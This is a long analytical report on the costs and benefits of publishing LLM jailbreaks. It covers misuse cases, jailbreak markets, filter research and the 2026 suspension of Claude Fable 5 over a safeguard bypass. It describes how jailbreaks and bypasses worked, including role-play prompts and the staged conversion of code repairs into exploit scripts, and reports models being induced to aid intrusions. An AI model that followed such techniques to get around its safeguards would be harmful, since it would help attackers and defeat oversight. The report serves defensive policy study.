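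A case from late 2025 shows that attackers can get help from a closed model. MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026* reports Anthropic's finding that a Chinese-backed group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and had succeeded in a few cases. AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making decisions at only four to six points in each attack. The group had clearly got Claude to do things it should have refused, but the article doesn't connect its success to a public prompt.

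By autumn 2026, Google was paying more attention to hacking systems that run with little human direction. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, summarises a September report on these systems, which also found attackers stealing access to paid AI services. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for November also covers such systems, including exploit_agent, which Matthews (2026) describes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. The system studied newly released software updates to work out which flaws they fixed, then attacked computers whose owners had not yet installed them. Google's researchers found victims' data on the operator's server, but Google did not disclose how many organisations it had broken into. The case is weak evidence on whether attackers benefit from public prompts, because a system like this could run on a model that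 doesn't refuse requests to help with hacking.

### Prompts for sale

Criminals also trade jailbreaks among themselves. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web*, a short note published by the security company ZeroFox on 16 June 2026, collects several examples. A user of the criminal forum Exploit wrote that cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale through channels and bots on the messaging app Telegram. Another person claimed on Telegram to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, but gave no prices.

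The most specific claim was about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. The next day, a Russian-speaking user of another forum said he had got past its restrictions on security topics. He shared a demonstration, the complete jailbreak file and an explanation. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 that summer, but the user's claim could still be true, since a jailbreak that works on one subject may not work on others.

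ZeroFox calls these jailbreaks "alleged" and reports no attack that used one. The note is good evidence that people want jailbreaks for new models within a day of release, but it provides only weak evidence that the jailbreaks being offered work.

There is better evidence for a trade in access to jailbroken models. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as an independent AI model, actually ran on jailbroken commercial models. If so, someone had a jailbreak that worked well enough to support a business, and customers could benefit from it without seeing the prompt or looking for one in a public archive.

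### Boko Haram

The most serious claims of successful use come from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that they told her both of the group's main factions had used chatbots to plan attacks, repair weapons and improve explosives. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

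Foreign operatives, some linked to Islamic State, came to the camps to train selected commanders. They brought laptops and explained how to prompt and jailbreak the models. One session drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. If a model still refused, trained users could ask the trainers for help or switch to another account. Both factions set up special units to run the accounts and pass answers to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had no access.

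According to these accounts, the safeguards failed more than once. The harm is harder to establish. Former members described more powerful bombs and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units, but Juelich did not measure how much AI had contributed and does not claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Some requests may not have needed a jailbreak, such as those from commanders who, according to ADF Magazine, asked AI how to get past the trenches around military bases.

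ADF Magazine also reports that the interviewees were last involved with the group in 2024, so their evidence concerns older models, and anything they said about training sessions in 2025 was presumably second-hand. CSIS, a Washington think tank, repeats a warning in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that many claims about AI and terrorism reflect imagined worst cases. It expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Juelich's interviewees described actual use, but the gains they described were also gradual.

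Nobody has reported where the trainers got their jailbreaks. The Decoder writes that Islamic State has reportedly offered such training since 2023, when prompts that anyone could copy from Reddit worked very well on ChatGPT. The trainers may have used those prompts, in which case publication helped people who never visited a jailbreak forum, or they may equally have written their own. The commanders also received equipment, paid accounts and coaching, which a public archive does not supply.

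Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention Russian cybercriminals using jailbreaks, but do not say whether the prompts were public or what damage followed.

| Case | Did the jailbreak work? | Harm | Where the jailbreak came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked groups using Gemini, report of January 2025 | No | None from these attempts | Public prompts |
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Yes | A few break-ins | No link to a public prompt |
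| Xanthorox, report of February 2026 | Yes, on commercial models | Unknown | Unknown |
| Offers on forums and Telegram, June 2026 | Claimed | None shown | For sale or shared by forum users |
| Boko Haram, members active until 2024 | Yes, according to former members | Described but not measured | Taught in person |

All the attackers known to have used public prompts failed. This may partly be because investigators can easily recognise a prompt copied word for word from a website, while one that an attacker has adapted, or learned from somebody who found it online, leaves no obvious trace of where it came from.

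### What attackers could have used instead

Even a public jailbreak that works may add little to what attackers can already do. Suppose 100 attackers try the same public prompt and 40 get an answer they can use. Thirty of those 40 could have got an equally good answer from an open-weight model, and six of the other ten could have bought or written a jailbreak. The prompt's success rate is 40%, but it made a difference to only four of the attackers.

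Open-weight models are the main reason to expect that few attackers benefit from public prompts. An attacker who privately runs one with its safeguards disabled has no account to lose and leaves no record with a developer. Such a model will often be good enough to write a phishing email or simple malware, and in those cases withholding a ChatGPT jailbreak protects nobody. As open-weight models become more capable, this will be true of more tasks.

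Yet many attackers use closed models. Boko Haram's units paid for subscriptions on several platforms and moved to new accounts when old ones became risky. Xanthorox's sellers built their product on commercial models, and other criminals steal access to paid services. They do this partly because running a large model themselves would take expensive hardware and some skill. Some probably also want abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. Public jailbreaks are therefore likely to be most useful for the hardest tasks, where the best closed models are ahead, and to people who can't set up their own model.

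Attackers may also get what they want from a closed model without a special prompt, which would make published jailbreaks less useful to them. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that ordinary conversation is often enough. It cites tests from February 2026 in which the company Alice checked whether frontier models would help a lone attacker develop weapons, mainly biological ones.

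Bought prompts are a less reliable substitute for public ones. A buyer on Telegram cannot easily check that a prompt works before paying, and the seller may have copied it from a free website. A public archive that tests its prompts on current models does that checking for everyone, including criminals. If archives stopped publishing, sellers might charge more or run short of material, but no study has traced where their prompts come from.

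Attackers can also find jailbreaks themselves, at a cost that varies enormously by model. Publishing a jailbreak saves an attacker very little money if the target is a model like Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI's random search broke cheaply, but it could save a great deal for the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks.

But most of the building blocks of FAR.AI's search were already public, and without them even breaking Grok 4.5 would have cost more. One more prompt may give attackers almost nothing new, although the whole public stock has helped them considerably. Supporters of open release usually defend the release of a single prompt, which is why Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to judge the policy of the whole field instead.

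### The missing comparison

No published study compares attackers who have a public jailbreak tool with similar attackers who don't. Researchers could adapt the design of *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), which studied how 92 people with different kinds of expertise created jailbreaks. They could give a random half of a similar group access to a public archive, while letting everyone use a search engine and an open-weight model. The difference between the two halves' results would estimate how much the archive helped.

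The researchers would have to measure whether people completed a task, because a detailed answer from a jailbroken model can still be wrong or useless. To study weapons-related tasks, they would need a harmless task that requires similar skills. They would also need to test people at several levels of skill, because they could infer little about a state-backed group with months to work from volunteers who spent an afternoon.

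Developers could learn more by comparing the prompts from banned accounts with public archives, as JailbreakHunter does with conversation logs, and counting how many accounts had copied a known prompt and how many got a harmful answer. They could also check whether a particular kind of misuse increases in the days after someone publishes a jailbreak. This would miss anyone who took the prompt to an open-weight model, and a quick fix by the developer would leave only a short period to study. Still, it would produce rates, which can't be calculated from Google's "handful" of failed attempts because Google did not say how many attempts or accounts it had examined.

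## Whether defenders benefit from public prompts

Researchers have measured the value of adversarial prompts to defenders much more directly than their value to attackers. A few examples are often enough to train a filter that blocks many similar prompts. It is less clear that the examples need to be public, because developers can also collect them privately, and some recent defences hardly use them.

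### How a prompt becomes a defence

A developer collects jailbreaks that have worked and has a language model write many variations on them. The developer then mixes these with harmless prompts, uses them to train either the model being protected or a separate filter, and checks whether the system has begun to refuse harmless requests. Filters are usually quicker. *JailbreaksOverTime* notes that retraining a large model is so slow and expensive that its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

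In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works when the developer has seen very few examples. They gave the defence one successful example of each of six published types of attack, including ciphers and conversations that escalate gradually. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per type, aimed at other harmful requests. The team used these to train Llama Guard 2, a small open-weight filter that reads each prompt before the main model does. Because a filter could stop every jailbreak by blocking almost everything, they set its threshold so that the system would refuse about as many harmless requests as before. The phrase filter that Hong and colleagues tested also blocked some harmless requests.

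The trained filter cut the average success rate of new prompts of the same six types by 99.6% across three target models. On variants it had not seen, such as requests in a different cipher, it cut the rate by 93.6%. Much of this came from the imitations. When the team trained the filter only on repeated copies of the original examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it had all the imitations. A cheaper defence, which used text patterns written by a language model to match the attacks, also worked well on the attacks it had seen but lost much more of its effect on the variants.

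The unseen attacks in this experiment were variants of familiar ones. Nobody tried to defeat the filter after learning how it worked, though Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might. The test of harmless requests was also somewhat easy, because its conversations came from the same public dataset as the training conversations, WildChat.

The method also depends on the developer noticing a new jailbreak before it does much damage. Peng and colleagues think the method suits harms that require a long series of exchanges, since the developer has time to react. If a single answer can cause great harm, the first successful attacker may get that answer before the developer updates the filter.

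This procedure doesn't require public prompts. Peng and colleagues suggest that developers find new jailbreaks by monitoring their own services and paying for private reports. But their experiment benefited from openness, because they produced the attacks with public software that implements published methods.

### Filters trained on public collections

Researchers without a service to monitor have to rely on what others publish. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues combined 1,405 jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had gathered from forums and websites with 78 from another study. They varied the wording by translating prompts into Spanish and back and by swapping in synonyms. They then trained BERT, a language model that is tiny by current standards at 110 million parameters, to detect jailbreaks. It caught 98.3%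 of the jailbreaks they had held back for testing.

The team simulated a new technique by removing one type of jailbreak from the filter's training data and then testing the filter on only that type. Across five types, the filter caught between 92% and 100% of the prompts. It did worst on prompts that make a moral case for breaking the rules, which are the least like the others.

These results probably overstate how well the filter handles new types of prompt. A classifier had assigned most of the type labels, and Hawkins and colleagues reported only that its accuracy was above 80%, so some prompts of the "new" type probably stayed in the training data. The filter's overall accuracy of 98.4% also implies that it wrongly flagged about 1.6% of harmless prompts. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly block about 16,000 of them.

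*JailbreaksOverTime* used a more realistic test, training a filter on early prompts and testing it on later ones. The team, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, combined ten months of public jailbreaks from 2023 with real harmless conversations. A filter trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. With the threshold set to flag one harmless prompt in 1,000, a filter retrained weekly caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the original.

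The filter was retrained on its own labels for incoming prompts, so nobody had to label them by hand. A company with many users could therefore start with a public collection and keep its filter up to date with its own traffic. A university has no such traffic, so it must wait for somebody to publish new prompts. The starting collection also has to be large enough. When the team started with one week of labelled prompts instead of a month, the self-trained filter performed worse than one retrained on human labels.

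Neither approach helps much against truly new attacks. The retrained filter caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks from two automated methods absent from its training data. The team's other detector takes a prompt that has produced a harmful answer, replaces the request inside it with ten other harmful requests, and checks how many kinds of harmful answers the prompt can produce. It caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks without training on jailbreaks, but did worse than the filter on familiar ones.

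Public prompts also take work to prepare. The Berkeley team started with 2,674 distinct prompts from the collection by Shen and colleagues and kept only about 900, the jailbreaks that would work with a range of requests. More than 1,000 of the prompts it dropped were long stories written to get explicit content.

### Training without published jailbreaks

Anthropic trains some of its filters from written rules. In the chemical weapons example in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the rules list permitted subjects, such as school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as buying restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers on both kinds of subject, and the developers vary them through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques. The developers also give a model descriptions of known techniques and ask it to write new attacks. A description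 can therefore replace a collection of working prompts, provided the developer has a model that will write attacks.

With these filters, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that the developers had kept out of training, compared with 14% without the filters. The filters raised refusals on Anthropic's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version flags only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

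People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the newer version, and nobody found a prompt that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. It may still be breakable. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate design described in the same paper, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

The redesign began with weaknesses Anthropic found in its own testing. After an average of 27 hours' work, testers had found four jailbreaks that got the older system to answer every question in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A developer that can pay for this kind of testing needs public prompts less than other defenders do.

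*AttentionSwitch* (2026) is the most direct test of whether jailbreaks improve training. Its defence adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that control how it uses earlier text. A version trained only on plain harmful requests rejected 96.44% of attacks. Another, trained on the same kind of requests plus hand-written jailbreaks and computed attack strings, rejected 96.58%. A version trained only on hand-written jailbreaks did best, at 98.32%, so real jailbreaks may help a little. All the versions had an over-refusal rate of 10% to 11%, which would annoy users of many products.

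If other defences behave the same way, a dataset of plain requests would provide most of the benefit at very little risk. But this is only one method, and it requires access to the model's internals.

### How long published prompts keep working

The harm from publishing a prompt depends partly on how soon it stops working, which no study has measured on hosted models. A prompt's exact wording seems to stop working much sooner than the idea behind it, since small changes revived prompts that OpenAI had blocked in 2023, and FAR.AI's new combinations of public techniques still worked on some models in 2026.

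Some old jailbreak wording still has an effect. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) used "Do Anything Now" prompts, a family of role-play jailbreaks from ChatGPT's first year, as a baseline for their own method. On average across ten models, the prompts raised the success rate of harmful requests from 18.4% to 27.4%. Most attempts failed, but the test tried several prompts on many of the requests, and at least one prompt worked for an average of 42.1% of requests per model.

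Published prompts can keep working longest on open-weight models, because copies already in use stay the same unless their owners change them. Small models are probably the worst affected, because they were far more vulnerable than large ones to the well-known attacks that Maple and colleagues used, and they are the easiest to run on a personal computer.

Publication doesn't guarantee that defenders will use a prompt, either. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open filters from developers such as Meta, Google and Alibaba. On average, the filters missed about 46% of a sample of public jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, though developers had had roughly two years to collect them. This figure overstates the danger, since the model behind the filter might still refuse. Some of the sampled prompts may also have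 contained no harmful request for the filter to detect. Even so, it is hard to argue that publishing those prompts led to reliable protection.

### Training to the test

Developers can also misuse public prompts by training on them to pass a particular test. Young looked for signs of this by comparing the filters' accuracy on 1,300 public prompts with their accuracy on 145 new ones he wrote, mostly requests with a business or research pretext. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the best filter on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% to 33.8% on the new ones. The most consistent filter, from IBM, dropped only from 56.2% to 49.7%.

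The comparison isn't quite fair, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless conversations, which most filters handle well, while only ten of the new prompts were harmless. When the harmless prompts are approximately removed using Young's totals, Qwen3Guard still drops from about 90% to about a third, so its decline is real. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B seems to fall from 51.1% to 24.8% when harmless prompts are included, but it caught only about a fifth of the harmful public prompts and did little or no worse on the new harmful ones.

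Young accepts that he can't prove any developer trained on the public prompts. His new prompts also differed in style, and he designed them to be difficult. Whatever the cause, a company that chose Qwen3Guard for its score on the public prompts would have been badly misled about how it handled the new ones.

Training a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak can also raise its safety score. A system that does nothing is perfectly safe, so Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores together with scores for ordinary ability.

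Benchmarks of all kinds lose value as developers get used to them. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 AI benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead people. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, multiplies the severity of each problem by its likelihood and gives points for precautions that reduce either. For example, if developers can run a test as often as they like, the severity is 0.8 and the likelihood starts at 1. MLCommons restricts repeated runs of its AILuminate benchmark, which lowers the likelihood to 0.3 and the risk from 0.8 to 0.24.

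BenchRisk adds up these reductions to give each benchmark a "longevity" score from 0 to 100, which measures how well it is protected against losing its value over time. AILuminate scored 75, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning puzzles, scored 52. Developers don't have access to the test data for either one. None of the other 24 benchmarks scored above 28, and six scored 0. The public version of ARC-AGI scored 9, and the red-teaming conversations that Anthropic released in 2022 scored 5.

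These scores are expert judgments of risk, not estimates of how many months a benchmark will last. Several of the people who produced them had worked on AILuminate, which ranked first. McGregor and colleagues compared the scores with how quickly models had improved on seven benchmarks. Models took longest to improve on the private ARC-AGI test, but they consider seven benchmarks too few to support any conclusion. They did not score JailbreakBench or HarmBench, the best-known public jailbreak tests. They accept that a downloadable benchmark may do more for research even if it stops being useful sooner.

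Zhang and colleagues propose to keep replacing the prompts. Their system, JBDistill, runs existing attacks on a few small models and selects a test set from the resulting prompts. Once models can resist one set, the makers can produce another with little human work, adding newer attacks and models. A set of 500 prompts developed on four small models succeeded 81.8% of the time on ten others. A second set, which shared no prompts with the first, ranked the ten models in nearly the same order, disagreeing about only 4 of the 45 possible pairs (a rank correlation of 0.822).

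Fresh wording prevents a model from passing by memorising prompts, but a developer can still train against the attack types, which stayed the same in the second set. JBDistill also doesn't test whether models answer harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A program that keeps a benchmark difficult also supplies prompts that work on most models. Zhang and colleagues see no significant risk in releasing the code, since the attacks it uses are already public. A benchmark's owner could still keep it difficult by running the program privately and publishing only the scores.

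### Who needs the full text

Large developers can learn a lot from a good jailbreak even if it is never made public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to pool jailbreaks in shared datasets for training filters, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data. A clearinghouse could host these datasets securely. This would help developers whose testers had missed an attack, but universities and small companies would benefit only if the clearinghouse gave them access.

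Most small companies download a filter or use whatever comes with their model rather than train their own, so public prompts help them only if the filter's maker has learned from those prompts. A company choosing between filters needs attacks that the makers haven't seen, preferably ones that resemble its own customers' requests. No public collection can supply these for long. Software that generates new prompts is more useful for this, but also more useful to attackers.

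Academics benefit most directly. The Sydney and Berkeley studies both depended on jailbreaks that other people had published, and merged collections such as JAILBREAKDB save researchers the trouble of finding them. Ordinary users benefit only when somebody turns this research into a working defence, and they are inconvenienced when that defence blocks harmless requests.

| Defensive task | What it requires |
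|---|---|
| Block a prompt that is already circulating | The full prompt, for whoever maintains the model or filter |
| Train a filter against similar prompts | A few full examples, or descriptions and a model that will write attacks |
| Look for a newly discovered type of attack | A description |
| Compare several filters | The same full prompts for each, unknown to their makers |
| Study why prompts work or how they spread | A large collection of full prompts |
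| Decide whether an agent may make payments | Success rates by type of attack |

Researchers who need full prompts can often use old ones. *JailbreaksOverTime*, published in 2025, relied on jailbreaks from 2023, many of which OpenAI had blocked by the end of that year. Waiting a year or two for a collection would do this kind of work little harm. The delay would matter more to a small company that maintains its own filter, because attackers could use a prompt against its product long before the company was allowed to see it.

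## How severe a jailbreak is and who decides

People who disagree about releasing a jailbreak often disagree about how dangerous it is. In June 2026 the US government treated one jailbreak as a threat to national security, while the model's developer considered it minor. The dispute took two of the most capable AI models out of use for more than two weeks and led Anthropic to propose a scale for grading jailbreaks.

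### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for help with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and outside firms spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch and found no universal jailbreak. The Miami Herald cites a person close to Anthropic as saying the government had also approved the release.

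Pliny soon claimed to have bypassed the safeguards by using several AI agents together. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic denied that the posted examples proved a real jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a different bypass and reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of it on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, not only Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least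 five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Later that afternoon the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

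The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional classifier.

### What the Amazon researchers had found

Katie Moussouris, a bug-bounty specialist, has given the most detailed outside account of Amazon's report, which Anthropic had sent her privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to make ordinary repairs. The researchers then turned its output, by hand and in several steps, into scripts for testing the repairs.

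Moussouris does not think the safeguards should have stopped any of this. People who defend software routinely find flaws, fix them and check the fixes, and she argued that blocking such requests would make the model worse at this work. But a script that tests a fix often has to trigger the flaw in the unfixed program, so an attacker may be able to use the script too.

Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). CyberScoop reports that dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so their letter shows how much they value the model but is not an independent judgment of the jailbreak.

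Anthropic accepted that the researchers had bypassed its safeguards but thought they had gained almost nothing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers have a "safety margin", meaning they block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Getting a harmless request past the classifiers bypasses them without producing anything dangerous, and Anthropic placed Amazon's technique in this category. A more serious jailbreak would unlock one harmful behaviour, and a universal one would unlock a whole class of them.

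To support this, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Moussouris also expected other leading models to find the same flaws.

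### The government's case

Officials were more concerned about the abilities the safeguards were supposed to contain. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the level set by Mythos. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. That would be an extremely serious jailbreak, but it doesn't match the report Moussouris and Anthropic describe. None of the officials quoted in these articles gave an example of an answer that a weaker model couldn't have produced.

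The government's concern is harder to dismiss in a narrower form, which is that the technique might let Fable 5 find subtler flaws than those the researchers tested it on. According to Moussouris, the flaws in the test were already known or had been planted. Weaker models could find them too, so the test showed little about how Fable 5 would do with subtler, undiscovered ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe trying it on harder code.

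Officials had other reasons for acting. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a concern that China could copy the model by training another on its answers. It also reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak not serious and refused to fix it. A senior White House official told Politico, as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, that officials had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that the first call had included no details of the problem, only the request to remove Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

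The clearest official explanation came from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

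Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell what the risk evaluation was based on. In August a group of senators complained about the lack of transparency, noting in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) that the department had cited an undisclosed security concern, "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding".

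### The cost of the repair

The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Moussouris objected to the fix in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She wrote that defenders do routine coding and debugging every day, and that most organisations will never qualify for access to Mythos. Attackers can use foreign and open-weight models that US export controls don't cover. She also expected other American developers to make their safeguards oversensitive for fear of receiving a similar order. Neither she nor Anthropic gives a figure for how much defensive work the new classifier blocks. But if she is right that the original finding was harmless, users are getting more refusals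 and no extra safety.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it can't grade a jailbreak that produces, say, instructions for a chemical weapon. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

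The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first two measure what the jailbreak gives an attacker, and the other two measure how quickly it could cause real harm.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts |
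| Breadth | How many different attack tasks it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort turns the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

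Capability gain, which Anthropic also calls uplift, concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter a week to get working may still give an experienced hacker something valuable. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the answers. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed flaws and only two are real, an attacker needs expertise to find the real ones, so the capability gain score is lower.

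The grader starts with capability gain. If it is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the other axes don't matter. Otherwise, the grader adds up the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level, which the grader can then raise but not lower. The grader can raise it if the jailbreak produces a single very dangerous answer, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak rarely works. The grader can also raise it if the weakness will take a long time to fix, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with other known ones to do more harm.

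Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have given attackers something new and received a serious grade. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

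Anthropic applies the same reasoning to what Fable 5's classifiers should block. It wants them to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. It considers flaws that other tools can already detect low-risk for the model to find, though the classifiers still block many such requests as part of the safety margin. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's technique provided no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0.

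### What publication does to the grade

Publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity on Anthropic's scale. A jailbreak that took months to develop and was reported privately by a trusted researcher scores zero for discoverability, but gets the full score once someone posts it. The scale therefore supports withholding prompts that give attackers a large advantage, but not those with no capability gain, which stay at CJS-0 even after publication.

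Suppose, as an invented example, that each axis runs from 0 to 4 and all four count equally. A secret jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 3 for ease of weaponization and 0 for how easy it is to find has a total of 8. Once it is public, the last score rises to 4 and the total to 12. Anyone deciding whether to publish should therefore score the jailbreak as if it were already public, because publication would end the secrecy that keeps its current score lower.

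Adding the scores also produces odd comparisons. In the same example, a public jailbreak that scores 1 for capability gain and 4 on everything else totals 13. A secret one that scores 4 on the first three axes totals 12, although it would be far more dangerous if it leaked. The totals may be acceptable for deciding what to repair today, but they would be a poor guide to which prompts to store most carefully.

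Different kinds of public tool affect different axes. An archive of full prompts makes each one easy to obtain. Software that adapts a jailbreak to new requests and retries after a refusal can also make the jailbreak easier to use, which raises its score for ease of weaponization. A leaderboard that shows only success rates has little effect on either axis, because readers don't learn the technique.

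These tools' measurements are not enough to grade a jailbreak, because a prompt that works 90% of the time could still be rated CJS-0. Results across many requests give some idea of breadth, but to estimate capability gain, a tester would have to give the same task to weaker models and ordinary software and compare the results, as Anthropic did with Amazon's findings.

A jailbreak's capability gain usually falls as other tools gain the same abilities, which is an argument for releasing some prompts after a delay. But the grade applies to a jailbreak of a particular model. If an old prompt also works on a much more capable new model, its capability gain may rise again. An archive would therefore need to test old prompts on new models before releasing them.

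On 24 July Pliny, who published jailbreaks on principle, withheld one that they called universal. If the description was accurate, the jailbreak would probably score high for breadth, and posting it would have added to its severity. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that summer, but this doesn't refute such claims, because it tried only fixed attacks and expert testers had already broken GPT-5.6. The public can't check a jailbreak that its finder keeps private, and the word "universal" is ambiguous. FAR.AI uses it for prompts that work on most requests in one area, whereas Anthropic's June statement refers to a wide range of hacking abilities.

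### Who should give the grade

Developers have an incentive to give jailbreaks low severity grades, because a serious grade can lead to an urgent repair, more refusals for paying customers or, as happened to Anthropic, the loss of a product. Sacks accused Anthropic of acting on this incentive. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* quotes him as saying that the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

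The draft forbids a developer to lower the calculated level, but the developer can still give low scores on the axes used to calculate it. The score for capability gain is especially open to dispute because it depends on which other tools the grader counts as available. A developer can also keep the discoverability score low by requiring researchers to stay silent, as the bug bounties do. Silence is a sensible precaution while a jailbreak still works, but it also makes the developer's grade harder to challenge.

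A government that graded jailbreaks would have different weaknesses. Willison complained that people without technical knowledge had been told for months that models able to "craft cyber attacks" were uniquely dangerous, and now seemed ready to ban any model that could help secure code. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic over military use of its models. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that this hostility raised "serious questions" about whether national security was the real motive.

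The government's legal power to act on its own grade is uncertain too. The Harvard Law Review notes that no one has settled whether an AI company "exports" anything when it answers a prompt from a foreign user. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

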